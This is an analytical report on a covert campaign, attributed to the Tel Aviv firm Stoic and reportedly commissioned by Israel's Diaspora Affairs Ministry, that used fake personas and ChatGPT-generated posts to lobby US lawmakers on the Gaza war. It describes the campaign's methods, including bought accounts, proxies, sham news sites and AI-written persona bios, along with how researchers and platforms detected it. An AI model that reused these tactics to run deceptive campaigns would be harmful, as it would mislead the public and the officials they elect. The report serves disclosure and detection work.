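# Israel's covert AI influence campaign aimed at US lawmakers, and what it shows about democracies

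## Covert influence by democracies before 2023, and how this campaign was commissioned

From October 2023 until the middle of 2024, Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran hundreds of fake social media accounts that urged members of the US Congress, particularly Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military during the war in Gaza. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans, and Stoic used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write many of their posts. In June 2024, The New York Times reported in *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024) that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The newspaper cited documents and four unnamed current and former members of the ministry. The ministry denied involvement and any connection to Stoic. Stoic's role is less contested. OpenAI and Meta,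 which owns Facebook and Instagram, both identified the firm as the operator, and it did not answer reporters' questions.

Work on the campaign began in October 2023, according to the officials and documents behind the New York Times story. That was within weeks of the Hamas attack of 7 October and less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many accounts date the affair to 2024, when it became public. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz first reported on the network in March of that year, Meta and OpenAI published their findings at the end of May, and the ministry's alleged role came out a week later.

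### The terms

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or policy while hiding who is behind it, even if its messages are true. The operators usually run social media accounts under fake personas, which are invented people with names, photographs and biographies. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) defines "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Meta removes such networks whatever they post and whoever runs them, so a removal is evidence that a network was fake. It is usually harder to establish who ordered and paid for the network.

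Israel tries to win over foreign opinion mostly in the open. Israelis call these efforts hasbara, Hebrew for "explanation", and they include spokesmen, embassy accounts, advertising and briefings for foreign journalists. Critics consider the word a euphemism for propaganda. It is still the term Israeli decision-makers use most, according to Tor and Dayan (2026) in *Israel's Deteriorating Image as a Threat to National Security*, a paper from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv.

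Whether the Stoic campaign is a precedent for other democracies depends on what "precedent" means. If it means the first case of its kind, one earlier example refutes the claim. If it means evidence of an existing practice, earlier examples support the claim, because they make it more likely that this campaign was one of several. Lawyers and diplomats often use the word for an act that makes later ones more acceptable. In that sense, earlier examples matter little, and the claim depends on whether anyone faced consequences and whether other governments did the same.

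### Fake accounts before generative text

Israel's Foreign Ministry announced a partly covert programme in 2009, after that winter's war in Gaza. The ministry budgeted about $150,000 for an "internet warfare team", The National reported in *Israel deploys cyber team to spread positive spin*, to pay people to post pro-Israel replies on websites around the world. Kuperboim, in *Thought-police is here*, a hostile column on the Israeli news site Ynet, said the ministry wanted young people who spoke a foreign language and were studying communication, political science or law, or veterans of military units that analyse information. Ilan Shturman, the official in charge, told the business newspaper Calcalist, in an interview quoted by Cook in *Twitterers Paid to Spread Israeli Propaganda*, that they would write "as net-surfers and as citizens" from a prepared list of messages and would not necessarily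 identify themselves as Israelis. Huo (2024), in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers*, notes that the official gave Americans as an example of the people to influence.

The team was easy to attribute to the ministry, which had put it in its budget and discussed it with the press. The sponsor was concealed only in the individual comments. The budget and press statements show what the ministry intended, but they do not establish what the team went on to post.

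In December 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed 84 Facebook accounts, 14 Instagram accounts, six pages and nine groups that originated in France (Gleicher and Agranovich, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, 2020). They mainly targeted Mali and the Central African Republic, which was about to hold an election. The operators posed as locals, praised the French military and criticised Russia's role in the region. They also argued with a rival Russian network, and each side accused the other of being fake. Facebook found links to "individuals associated with French military" and told the Associated Press that it had never before acted against a network tied to people associated with a Western government (*Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*). The research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied the same accounts.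 In *More Troll Kombat*, they noted that Facebook had not blamed the French state or its armed forces as institutions, and said that they had no evidence of institutional involvement either.

The same researchers described a larger pro-Western effort in August 2022. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) covers a series of covert campaigns over almost five years, aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The operators set up sham news outlets and gave their fake personas faces made with generative adversarial networks, an older AI technique that can produce photographs of people who do not exist. The campaigns drew little attention, with the average tweet getting 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, although two videos reached hundreds of thousands of views. Neither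 Twitter nor Meta had publicly named an organisation at that point. Twitter gave the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta gave the United States. Three months later, Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military. It added that the network, whose personas posed as locals, had posted mainly during American business hours.

There is something like an admission for only the last of these operations. Reuters, in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), found at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that impersonated Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. The campaign began in spring 2020 and ended in mid-2021. Elsewhere in Asia, the US military told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged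 to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world, but would not give details.

Reuters also reconstructed how the US government came to authorise the vaccine campaign. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that put competition with China and Russia on the same level as active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department. Congress in the same year explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside areas of active hostilities. At least six senior diplomats objected to the campaign, without success. In summer 2020 Facebook warned the Pentagon that its own staff had easily spotted the campaign's accounts. The White House ordered a stop in spring 2021, and the Pentagon later restored part of the diplomats' say over such operations. In February 2024, however, the Pentagon awarded General Dynamics IT,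 the contractor on the campaign, a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

The last two American cases partly overlap, since the Stanford researchers had flagged some of the same accounts in 2022, according to Reuters. Even so, the earlier cases rule out the broadest claims that Israel's campaign was new. By October 2023 the US military had already posed as invented citizens, and a Western network had already used some AI-generated faces. A friendly country had also been a target, since the Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States. But none of the earlier cases involved text written by a language model or a campaign directed at the legislators of another democracy. US forces are not allowed to aim propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no evidence that they had. Experts consulted by The New York Times said Israel's campaign was the first documented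 case of the Israeli government organising a campaign to influence the US government, a narrower claim than some headlines made.

### October 2023

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry boosts wartime hasbara budget by NIS 63 million*, four Israeli ministries shared responsibility for hasbara when the war began. One of them, the Public Diplomacy Ministry, had existed only since the start of the year. Within days of the attack, the head of the National Public Diplomacy Directorate, which was meant to coordinate the ministries, gave the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs responsibility for public diplomacy abroad, alongside the Foreign Ministry. The public diplomacy minister, Galit Distel Atbaryan, resigned on 12 October. In a statement published by Israel National News, she wrote that the Diaspora Affairs Ministry had far more resources, personnel and powers than her own, and that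 every further day of running hers would waste public money. Ten days later the cabinet voted by telephone to close her ministry and, as The Jerusalem Post reported, moved its budget of NIS 23.8 million to rebuilding towns near the Gaza border. The Diaspora Affairs Ministry, which was led by the Likud politician Amichai Chikli and normally handled Israel's ties with Jews abroad, had become a principal agency for persuading foreigners.

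Officials already believed that hasbara had failed. On the day of the vote, unnamed officials told Ynet that Israel had no effective public relations and was relying on civilian initiatives. Some claimed that supporters of Hamas and other opponents were running more than a million bots, though the article gives no evidence for that figure. The Prime Minister's Office rejected the charge of disorder, citing a daily coordinating headquarters and 100 interviews with foreign media. *Israel Secretly Targeted American Lawmakers With Gaza War Influence Campaign* (Haaretz, 2024) reports that officials concluded Israel lacked the "digital assets" to answer a flood of pro-Palestinian posts, some of which denied the massacre. They thought it should acquire some, including avatars, which are fake accounts elaborate enough to pass for real people.

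Israel had made a similar diagnosis before. MERIP's *Another War Zone* (2010) recounts that an internal investigation into an earlier war blamed poor media coordination, and that the government created a national directorate to fix it. Tor and Dayan, who interviewed about 50 senior officials and experts in 2025, list defeat on social media among the failures of the Gaza war. But they trace the damage mainly to a long war without a clearly stated political aim, and to the lack of anyone in charge of the message. If they are right, fake accounts could not have fixed either problem.

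The recruiting started before the cabinet closed the Public Diplomacy Ministry. In October, dozens of Israeli technology start-ups received emails and WhatsApp messages inviting them to urgent meetings where they could become "digital soldiers" for Israel. The New York Times saw the messages, some of which came from government officials and others from start-ups and business incubators. The first meeting was in Tel Aviv in the middle of the month. Three attendees remembered an informal gathering of volunteers, with members of several ministries present. In recordings of the meetings, speakers invited the volunteers to become "warriors for Israel" and talked of running "digital campaigns" for the country.

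Some of this mobilisation was open. Words of Iron, a website that volunteers launched on 13 October, gave its users ready-made pro-Israel replies to post from their own accounts. *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages*, a study by the Atlantic Council's digital research laboratory, DFRLab, reports that the site's founder called it a joint initiative with the Diaspora Affairs Ministry and other government offices. DFRLab counted more than 5,000 users of the tool's hashtag on X in five months. Some of their accounts looked suspicious, but many seemed to belong to real people, including an Israeli diplomat in Miami. The ministry therefore already had an open way to flood politicians' replies when, according to its officials, it commissioned a covert one.

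On 16 January 2024, Haaretz reported, citing numerous unnamed sources, that Israel had made its "first-ever purchase" of a system for mass online influence campaigns (quoted in The Palestine Chronicle, 2024). The system included tools to map online audiences, monitor social media, and automatically create websites and content to suit each audience. The paper said that a weekly "hasbara forum" now brought ministries, the army and the security services together with technology firms and volunteers, and that a first campaign was already running. The Prime Minister's Office denied the report and said that Israel conducts its hasbara abroad openly.

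The description of the purchase as "first-ever" is doubtful, or at least depends on the word "mass". *Israeli Software to plant Propaganda on Social Media* (Informed Comment, 2017) reports that Buzzilla won an Israeli government tender in 2017 for software that had to be able to "plant an idea" in online discussions. The buyer's identity is also unclear. Haaretz described the buyer as "Israel" in January, as "an Israeli body" in March, in *Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA* (reposted by JFJFP), and as "an organization in Israel" by June. The June article presents the purchase and the covert campaign as one sequence but does not identify Stoic as the seller, so it is only a reasonable guess that the system was Stoic's own software.

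Israeli officials told The New York Times that the Diaspora Affairs Ministry ordered a campaign aimed at the United States and hired Stoic to run it. A message seen by the newspaper gives a budget of about $2 million, but does not show how much was paid. Money was certainly moving towards Chikli's side of the government. In mid-November, a Knesset subcommittee heard that the Foreign Ministry had run out of funds for public diplomacy abroad, and INSS noted that the division of labour between the two ministries was still taking shape during the war. Chikli told the Knesset that Israel should be "on the offensive" in the United States and that he had new money for it. *Israeli Documents Show Expansive Covert U.S. Influence Campaign*, Fang's joint investigation with the Guardian, put the advocacy spending that Chikli oversaw from October to May at NIS 32 million or more, about $8.6 million. Stoic's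 reported budget equals roughly a quarter of that.

### The contractor and Voices of Israel

The ministry had another party carry out the operation because it feared that exposure could entangle Israel in a crisis, according to Haaretz. Governments often outsource such work to hide their role, and the Pentagon had used a contractor too. However, the Pentagon's own review found that military leaders had kept too little control over their contractors, and that General Dynamics IT had been careless about hiding where the fake accounts came from, a person with knowledge of the review told Reuters. Besides concealment, Stoic could offer skills that a ministry is unlikely to have in-house. The firm says it was founded in 2017 and describes its business as political marketing and business intelligence. It advertised AI-backed campaigns on LinkedIn, but had removed the posts by the time the New York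 Times story appeared.

Besides Stoic, the candidates for the job included Voices of Israel, according to Haaretz. Voices of Israel is a public benefit company that received half of its original funding from the state and is not subject to Israel's freedom of information law. It began as Kela Shlomo (Solomon's Sling), became Concert in 2018, and took its present name in 2022. Fang traces the idea for the company to 2017, when officials at the Ministry of Strategic Affairs wanted an organisation "outside the government" that could respond quickly to attacks on Israel's image. Gilad Erdan, then the minister, imagined a "PR commando unit". Concert later funded American advocacy groups.

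The war revived the company under Chikli. According to a government budget document of 1 November 2023, Voices of Israel would freeze its earlier campaigns and support the war effort instead. Chikli told the Knesset that month of 80 programmes to be carried out "in the 'Concert' way". The ministry therefore already had a partner built to act at one remove from the state in the weeks when its officials say it hired Stoic. That makes Voices of Israel a plausible candidate for involvement, but Haaretz did not report that it got the job, and the company denied any connection to the campaign. One Israeli official told The New York Times that other companies might have been hired to run additional campaigns, but did not name them.

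## How the fake accounts, websites and AI-written text worked

The fullest public description of the network is *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024) by FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group that tracks online disinformation. The group collected posts from 1 November 2023 to 6 March 2024, counted what the accounts did and read the posts for their themes. It studied 449 fake accounts and 56,153 posts on X. On Facebook, where data are harder to collect, it found about 150 accounts and 1,140 comments (the study gives slightly different totals in two places). The group suspected that there were many more, and Meta's later removal of 510 Facebook accounts suggests it was right.

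The researchers sorted the X accounts into four groups. A core group of 338 carried out most of the political activity, and a second group posed as ordinary Israelis. The other two, "retweeters" and "responders", mostly promoted commercial content, such as a Thai gambling game, and only occasionally spread the network's messages. The total of 56,153 therefore includes a lot of ordinary spam. Politico's *Israel targeted more than 120 US lawmakers in disinformation campaign* (2024), which drew on FakeReporter's data, gives a better idea of the political volume, reporting more than 2,000 coordinated comments a week from around 600 fake profiles.

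The accounts promoted three outlets. Non-Agenda presented itself as a non-partisan news site with a liberal outlook, and UnFold Magazine offered stories from Israel and the Jewish world. The Moral Alliance celebrated values shared by Jews and Christians, sometimes quoting the New Testament. The New York Times counted three fake news sites, but The Moral Alliance had only social media pages when FakeReporter studied it. Non-Agenda and UnFold Magazine copied most of their articles from established media such as CNN. Haaretz reported in March that they also covered climate change, AI regulation and the Oscars. The researchers thought the operators wanted to attract non-political readers who would later see the pro-Israel material.

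Many of the fake personas began by stating their age, ethnicity, sex or faith, often wrongly. "David Taylor" called himself a middle-aged Jewish American man beside a photograph of a young Black man. DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA*, an early study of 114 of the accounts, found that 108 used publicly available stock images. Three used the same photograph of a Broadway actor who had died. Ten accounts in the network were named Rachel Cohen.

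### Accounts older than the war

Most of the core accounts were created before the Hamas attack. FakeReporter found that 225 of the 338 were created in September 2023. It reports this share as 70% rather than 67%, perhaps because its researchers left out accounts they could not date. Of the 225, 85% were created on 25 September. The pattern is stronger in DFRLab's sample, where 111 of 114 accounts were created on 25 or 28 September, some within minutes of each other.

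This is more simply explained by the operators buying existing accounts than by someone preparing the campaign almost two weeks before the event that prompted it. Such accounts are traded, and they keep their creation dates when sold. In Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) judged that the operators replaced disabled accounts with others "likely acquired from account farms", businesses that produce accounts in bulk. In a related network aimed at Canada, DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) found old profile pictures of apparent previous owners, posts in other languages, and accounts that had been inactive for years.

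The names on X also fit this explanation. Five accounts displayed the name Keisha Thompson, but their usernames began with names such as Rodriguez, Rogers and Ross, as if someone had renamed accounts registered for other people. UnFold Magazine's X account also opened on 25 September and did not post until 15 January, so it may have come from the same batch.

However, nobody has published a record of the purchase, and Meta's judgement concerns only its own platforms. Stoic could also have made the accounts itself and kept them for later use. Haaretz reports that the firm had a platform called Ma'acher for creating fake accounts in bulk and running them on several social networks at once. Either way, the accounts could have existed before anyone thought of using them in the war, so their creation dates are weak evidence of a plan made before 7 October.

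### How one message reached Congress

The network's posts mentioned UNRWA, the UN agency that aids Palestinian refugees, more than any other subject. In late January 2024, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported on an Israeli intelligence dossier alleging that 10% of the agency's staff in Gaza had ties to Hamas. On 30 January, the X accounts of the network's three outlets all posted the same screenshot of the Journal's article.

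DFRLab found that on 1 February more than 80 fake accounts posted the 10% claim in identical words, with a link to Non-Agenda's post. They posted it more than 250 times that day, often in replies to politicians and journalists. Within one minute, three accounts posted the text under posts by Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon and the journalist Mehdi Hasan. On Facebook, fake accounts asked "Have you seen this?" and linked to the outlets' articles.

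Some accounts varied the wording slightly, writing that recent reports "suggest", "claim", "show" or "confirm" the 10% figure, although the Western officials cited by The New York Times had not verified the dossier. One version asked readers not to spread misinformation. The allegation came from real newspapers, and Haaretz's first article said that the campaign was not pushing disinformation. At this stage, the campaign mainly deceived readers about who was speaking, since one operator was behind what looked like dozens of unconnected, alarmed Americans.

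Many replies were unrelated to the posts they answered. When Torres wrote about fire safety on 8 December, a fake account replied that "Hamas is perpetrating the conflict".

### Which lawmakers the accounts targeted

According to FakeReporter, 85% of the politicians targeted on X were Democrats. Of the politicians tagged, 90% of the Democrats were Black and 90% of the Republicans were white. These figures are partial because the researchers had checked only 56% of roughly 93,700 mentions of other accounts. After they excluded commercial accounts, nearly a third of the remaining mentions were of the network's own outlets and personas.

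Reports differ widely on how many lawmakers were targeted. The New York Times wrote that the operation "focused on more than a dozen" members of Congress, while Politico reported at least 128. Both relied on FakeReporter, and the figures are compatible if the first counts the lawmakers who received most of the replies and the second counts everyone who received one. The longer list extended well beyond Black Democrats and included the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer (Dier, 2024, *Israel Targets 128 US Lawmakers With Trolls*).

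The percentages must describe either the volume of mentions or a shorter list of politicians, rather than all 128 people. Otherwise, about 98 of the 128 would have been Black Democrats, and Congress had only about 60 Black members at the time. The concentration on Black Democrats is still well supported.

Torres received more replies than anyone else, which is odd for a persuasion campaign because he was already among Israel's firmest supporters in the party. The researchers guessed that the operators were trying to reach Black users who might read the replies to his posts. Other frequent targets included Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, and Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman, two prominent critics of the war. FakeReporter thought the general aim was to make American support for Israel look widespread.

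### The later websites

In 2024 the operators added sites for narrower audiences, and the content became harsher. United Citizens for Canada, which appeared in February, claimed to be a non-profit of worried citizens and portrayed Muslim immigrants as a threat to Canadian liberalism. Its supporting accounts replied to Canadian journalists much as the earlier accounts had replied to members of Congress. In one post the group presented a photograph taken in India in 2006 as evidence of events in Canada.

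In late April, as pro-Palestinian protests spread across American campuses, Non-Agenda and UnFold began promoting The Good Samaritan. A second FakeReporter report, published in June under the same title as the first, describes The Good Samaritan's interactive map, which marked universities green or red to show whether they were supposedly safe for Jewish students. Each university had a page with a graph of antisemitic incidents and a list of alleged "hate groups". FakeReporter could not tell where the data came from.

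The researchers then found four sites on one internet address associated with The Moral Alliance. One was United Citizens for Canada. Another, Arab Slave Trade, was mostly text copied from Wikipedia about Arab enslavement of Africans, and was probably meant for Black Americans. Serenity Now argued that young anarchists should oppose a Palestinian state because all states are artificial structures. The purpose of the fourth, The Human Fellowship, is unclear. Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist who studies hasbara, told Huo that the campaigns broadly aimed to divide Palestinians and Black Americans. Her explanation fits the slavery site and the earlier posts about Jewish support for the civil rights movement, but not the material on Canada.

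### What AI did

The best evidence on the use of language models comes from OpenAI, which supplied them. *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that Stoic's operators used the models to generate and edit three main kinds of text: articles for websites, comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and biographies of invented personas, based on variables such as age, gender and location. Some comments replied to the operation's own posts, so a post and the whole discussion beneath it could come from the same source. OpenAI found the operation's content on four websites: Non-Agenda, UnFold, The Good Samaritan and United Citizens for Canada.

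Many accounts used pictures of faces that appeared to come from generative adversarial networks, the older technique that pro-Western operators had used before 2022. Anyone can download such pictures for free. DFRLab counted 18 on Facebook and more than 50 on X in the Canadian network, including one that still carried the watermark of the site This Person Does Not Exist. Most of these pictures seem to belong to later accounts, since nearly all the accounts in DFRLab's first sample used stock photographs. FakeReporter also found one AI-altered video, in which a Muslim man appeared to call for sharia law in Canada.

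Nobody has established how much of the text was AI-written. The New York Times says that ChatGPT generated "many" of the posts, and Meta judged that "some" of the comments on its platforms were likely AI-generated, but neither gives a number. OpenAI does not say when the operators began using its models. The early self-descriptions follow a stock formula of age, sex and ethnicity. They look like the output of a persona generator, which would be consistent with early use of the models, but a person with a template could also have written them. No one has publicly matched them to OpenAI's records.

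The network posted the same sentences again and again, even though a language model can produce almost endless variations on a message, which would have helped to hide that the accounts were connected. One sentence, "I gotta reevaluate my opinions due to this new information", appeared in 118 posts, according to Dier. The operators also failed to catch mismatched photographs and biographies. AI probably made the text cheaper to produce, but it did not make the network hard to recognise. Franklin and colleagues wrote that Meta had seen no new AI-driven tactics that would impede its ability to disrupt such operations.

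### Stoic's other subjects

OpenAI's findings cover everything Stoic did with the banned accounts, including some activity with no apparent connection to Gaza. One set of Hebrew posts praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, and its leadership. The operators also tried to use the models to research Israelis who had commented on the union, but the models refused to supply personal information. In May 2024 the network began criticising India's ruling party, the BJP, and praising the opposition Congress party during the country's election. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity within 24 hours. The operators also appeared to be preparing a campaign for Ghana.

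Some accounts that had posted about Canada switched to the United States, India or the Histadrut. This is consistent with a contractor using the same accounts for several clients, but OpenAI did not name any clients.

This limits what one can attribute to the ministry. The officials who spoke to The New York Times described a campaign aimed at the United States, and Haaretz's sources said it also targeted Canada. Neither newspaper reported that the ministry ordered the work on India or the Histadrut. Posts that portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life are harder to attribute, because they were aimed at Americans and suited Israeli wartime messaging but could also have served another client. The totals for Zero Zeno therefore can't be used to measure the ministry's alleged campaign.

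### Reach

OpenAI rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), defines the steps as follows:

| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
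| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Stoic's accounts were active on several platforms, but OpenAI found no evidence that people outside the network had significantly amplified them. The Canadian campaign's YouTube channel had one video, which nobody had watched by 25 April. OpenAI cautioned that Meta and X had already disabled many accounts, so the engagement figures might be incomplete.

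FakeReporter found more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram, which Haaretz attributes to the three outlets. Meta, counting only its own platforms, reported about 500 accounts following the Facebook pages, fewer than 100 in the one group, and about 2,000 following the Instagram accounts. The counts may differ because most of the 40,000 were on X, which has not published its own figures. They may also cover different dates and accounts.

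Follower counts are not a reliable measure of how many people read the campaign's posts. Meta found that the campaign appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam, and told The New York Times that many of the 40,000 followers may have been bots. DFRLab found a Moral Alliance post with 448 shares when the page had one follower. The real users who responded on Facebook and Instagram were often hostile, and called the comments propaganda.

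These findings are good evidence that the campaign drew little engagement, but none of the investigations measured whether it affected any lawmaker. The Breakout Scale estimates impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works well for operations that need to go viral and less well for those that do not need wide exposure. A campaign aimed at Congress could be of the second kind, because an aide who reads the comments to gauge constituents' opinions might notice a reply that nobody likes or shares.

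There is no evidence that the campaign swayed lawmakers. The network's main push against UNRWA began on 28 January, after donor governments had started to suspend their funding, so it could not have caused the first suspensions. Any effect on later votes would be hard to isolate, because members of Congress were also hearing from open lobbyists, real constituents and the Israeli government. Comparing the targeted lawmakers with the rest would not settle the question, since the operators had chosen them partly by party and race. Torres told JTA that the reported campaign was "embarrassing" and "racist".

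## How the campaign was exposed, removed and traced to the ministry

Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation, was the first to describe the network publicly. On 2 February 2024 he wrote on X that he had found hundreds of fake accounts using fake websites to promote Israeli propaganda on X, Threads, Facebook and Instagram. He called it a "massive cross platform pro-Israel deception operation", according to Al Jazeera's *Pro-Israel online influencing operation has been targeting UNRWA*. He had noticed that the accounts used stolen photographs and that most were created on the same day.

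DFRLab followed on 14 February with its study of more than 130 suspicious accounts on X. It credited Jones with finding that two of the outlets shared a server, and it named no operator. The study mattered mostly because it reached Meta's investigators. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators started looking for the same activity on Facebook and Instagram after seeing it. Jones had also connected one of the accounts to other pro-Israel and anti-Muslim accounts on X, and the attention his post received led FakeReporter to open its own investigation.

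On 19 March, FakeReporter reported that the accounts were concentrating on American lawmakers, and published the first detailed technical evidence that one operator ran two of the websites. Israel was already under suspicion, and one username contained Hebrew letters, apparently typed by mistake. But Haaretz warned that nobody could identify the operators or their funders from social media analysis alone.

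DFRLab discovered the Canadian branch while monitoring the accounts it had already found, some of which began liking and reposting content from United Citizens for Canada. When DFRLab reported this on 28 March, Meta said it had "taken initial action to remove these assets". DFRLab saw signs of collaboration between the two networks but found a direct connection hard to establish. Two months later, Meta confirmed that they belonged to the same operation.

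Meta named Stoic on 29 May, and OpenAI did so the next day. On 5 June, four months after Jones's first post, FakeReporter revealed more websites and a trace of Stoic in their source code. The same day, The New York Times and Haaretz reported that the ministry had commissioned the work.

The operators continued in the meantime, and began promoting The Good Samaritan about a month after FakeReporter's first report. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) also describes more than fifty X accounts that replied to American politicians in April and May, accusing Qatar of sponsoring disorder on campuses, and presents evidence that may link these accounts to the earlier network. Publicity alone seems to have done little to deter the operators, though it did prompt the platforms to look for them.

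### What the companies removed

Meta took down 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group. According to Franklin and colleagues, automated systems had disabled a large portion of the accounts before the investigation began. Meta also banned Stoic from its platforms and sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it immediately stop breaking Meta's rules.

OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts operated from Israel but did not say how many. It could not delete posts from other companies' platforms, but it could stop the accounts from generating new text with its models, and its quick disruption of the Indian election work shows the advantage of doing so early. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) credits the company's own AI tools with shortening such investigations from weeks or months to days. OpenAI also shared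 technical indicators with other companies. Stoic could still have switched to another developer's model, and OpenAI's ban would not have revealed whether it did.

The same announcement covered four other operations, two from Russia and one each from China and Iran. Stoic was the only operator that OpenAI described as a commercial company. The announcement, which Haaretz noted was OpenAI's first report on disinformation made with its systems, thus included a firm from a close American ally.

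X removed some of the network. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) mentions that both Meta and X had disabled many accounts, and DFRLab had found suspended ones in March. But The New York Times found the campaign still active on X in June, with many of its posts still up. X did not respond to the newspaper, so it is unclear whether the company had investigated the accounts as one network or had only caught some of them as spam. The United Citizens for Canada website was also still online on 5 June, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM.

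### Why AI-written text did not hide the network

Meta says it looks for behaviour rather than content. Someone who uses a language model to write comments still has to obtain accounts, log in to them from somewhere and make them act together, all of which leaves traces. Stoic's replacement accounts, purchased likes and off-topic replies were traces of this kind. Meta also wrote that profile photographs with artificial faces had not affected its ability to find the networks behind them.

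The operators routed their activity through proxy servers in North America so that it appeared to come from there, and Meta credited them with "relative discipline" in concealing themselves. The New York Times called the campaign sloppy. Both descriptions can be right, because the newspaper was looking at mismatched biographies and stilted language, while Meta was looking at connections that ordinary users never see.

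Meta's argument is convincing for this campaign, but it does not generalize far. The company could judge only the networks it had found, and it was writing in May 2024 about the AI tools of that time. The outside researchers, whose work started Meta's investigation, also relied more on content than Meta did. If the wording had been more varied, Meta would still have had its account records, but the researchers would have lost one of their main clues.

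### From the websites to Stoic

Tracing the campaign to the ministry depends on three claims: that one operator ran the websites and accounts, that this operator was Stoic, and that the ministry commissioned Stoic's work. Each claim rests on a different kind of evidence, though people often treat them as one.

Anyone could check much of the evidence that a single operator ran the sites. FakeReporter found from hosting records that Non-Agenda and UnFold Magazine had once shared an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. This is weak evidence, because hosting companies often put unrelated sites on one machine. The two sites also contained the same Google tag, a piece of code that sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular Google account. The shared tag is stronger evidence because a site's owner has little reason to send this data to a stranger, although someone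 who copies a whole page can copy its tag by accident.

The later sites took more work to trace. FakeReporter noticed the words "Moral Alliance" in the hidden description of The Good Samaritan's home page. The researchers then searched online for sentences from the site. One search led to a Moral Alliance web address that redirected visitors to The Good Samaritan. Another led to a second Moral Alliance address, and a reverse lookup of its IP address led to the other four sites. One of them, The Human Fellowship, mentioned The Moral Alliance in its own text, apparently by mistake.

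FakeReporter concluded that the sites on this address "unmistakably" had the same operator. The shared address alone would not justify that word, but the address, leaked names and similar wording together make a strong case. OpenAI's findings support only part of this conclusion because they do not cover Arab Slave Trade, Serenity Now or The Human Fellowship, so the case for including those three depends on FakeReporter's work.

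The public evidence against Stoic comes from a mistake by the operators of the newly found sites, who left their source code exposed through Git, a system programmers use to manage code. The code referred to an account on the code-sharing website GitHub whose username resembled the name of a Stoic co-founder. The account had two public items: "stoico_back", whose name matches Stoic's web domain, and "farm_back", a basic tool for creating and managing social media users, which one would expect a firm running hundreds of fake personas to have. Someone removed both after FakeReporter had documented them. By the time Huo reported on the finding, the profile was no longer accessible, though traces remained in search results.

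A username is easy to imitate, and FakeReporter found this one after Meta had publicly named the company. Still, a forger would have had to plant the reference in the campaign's own code and mislead both OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI said outright that Stoic operated the network, while Meta said it had "found links to" the firm. Neither published its proof. In CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry*, a Meta spokesperson cites "a combination of technical and behavioral indicators" but declines to elaborate because details could help others evade detection.

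The agreement between Meta and OpenAI is strong evidence because Meta could see the social media accounts and OpenAI could see what people had asked its models to write. It may be weaker evidence than two wholly separate investigations would provide, since OpenAI exchanges information with other companies and drew on earlier public research. Stoic has offered no rebuttal. It declined repeated requests from Haaretz and did not answer The New York Times or NPR. Its LinkedIn page disappeared around the time the stories were published.

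### From Stoic to the ministry

Neither Meta nor OpenAI said who had hired Stoic, although OpenAI labelled it a "for-hire" operator. Such companies have records of accounts and log-ins, but not of the contracts and payments that could show who the client was. David Agranovich, who worked on disrupting such operations at Meta, told CyberScoop that commercial firms offer sophisticated influence services "while hiding the client who's behind them".

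Meta names political connections when it finds them. In the same report, Franklin and colleagues linked a network in Bangladesh to people associated with the governing Awami League, and one in Croatia to people in the youth wing of the governing HDZ. So Meta had probably not found a comparable link to the Israeli ministry. This is only weak evidence against the allegation, because hiding such a link is one reason to hire a contractor.

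The case against the ministry rests on news reports. The New York Times relied on documents and on four current and former members of the ministry, and Haaretz had its own sources. A ministry source would not confirm this campaign but told Haaretz that the ministry funded unofficial campaigns as well as official ones.

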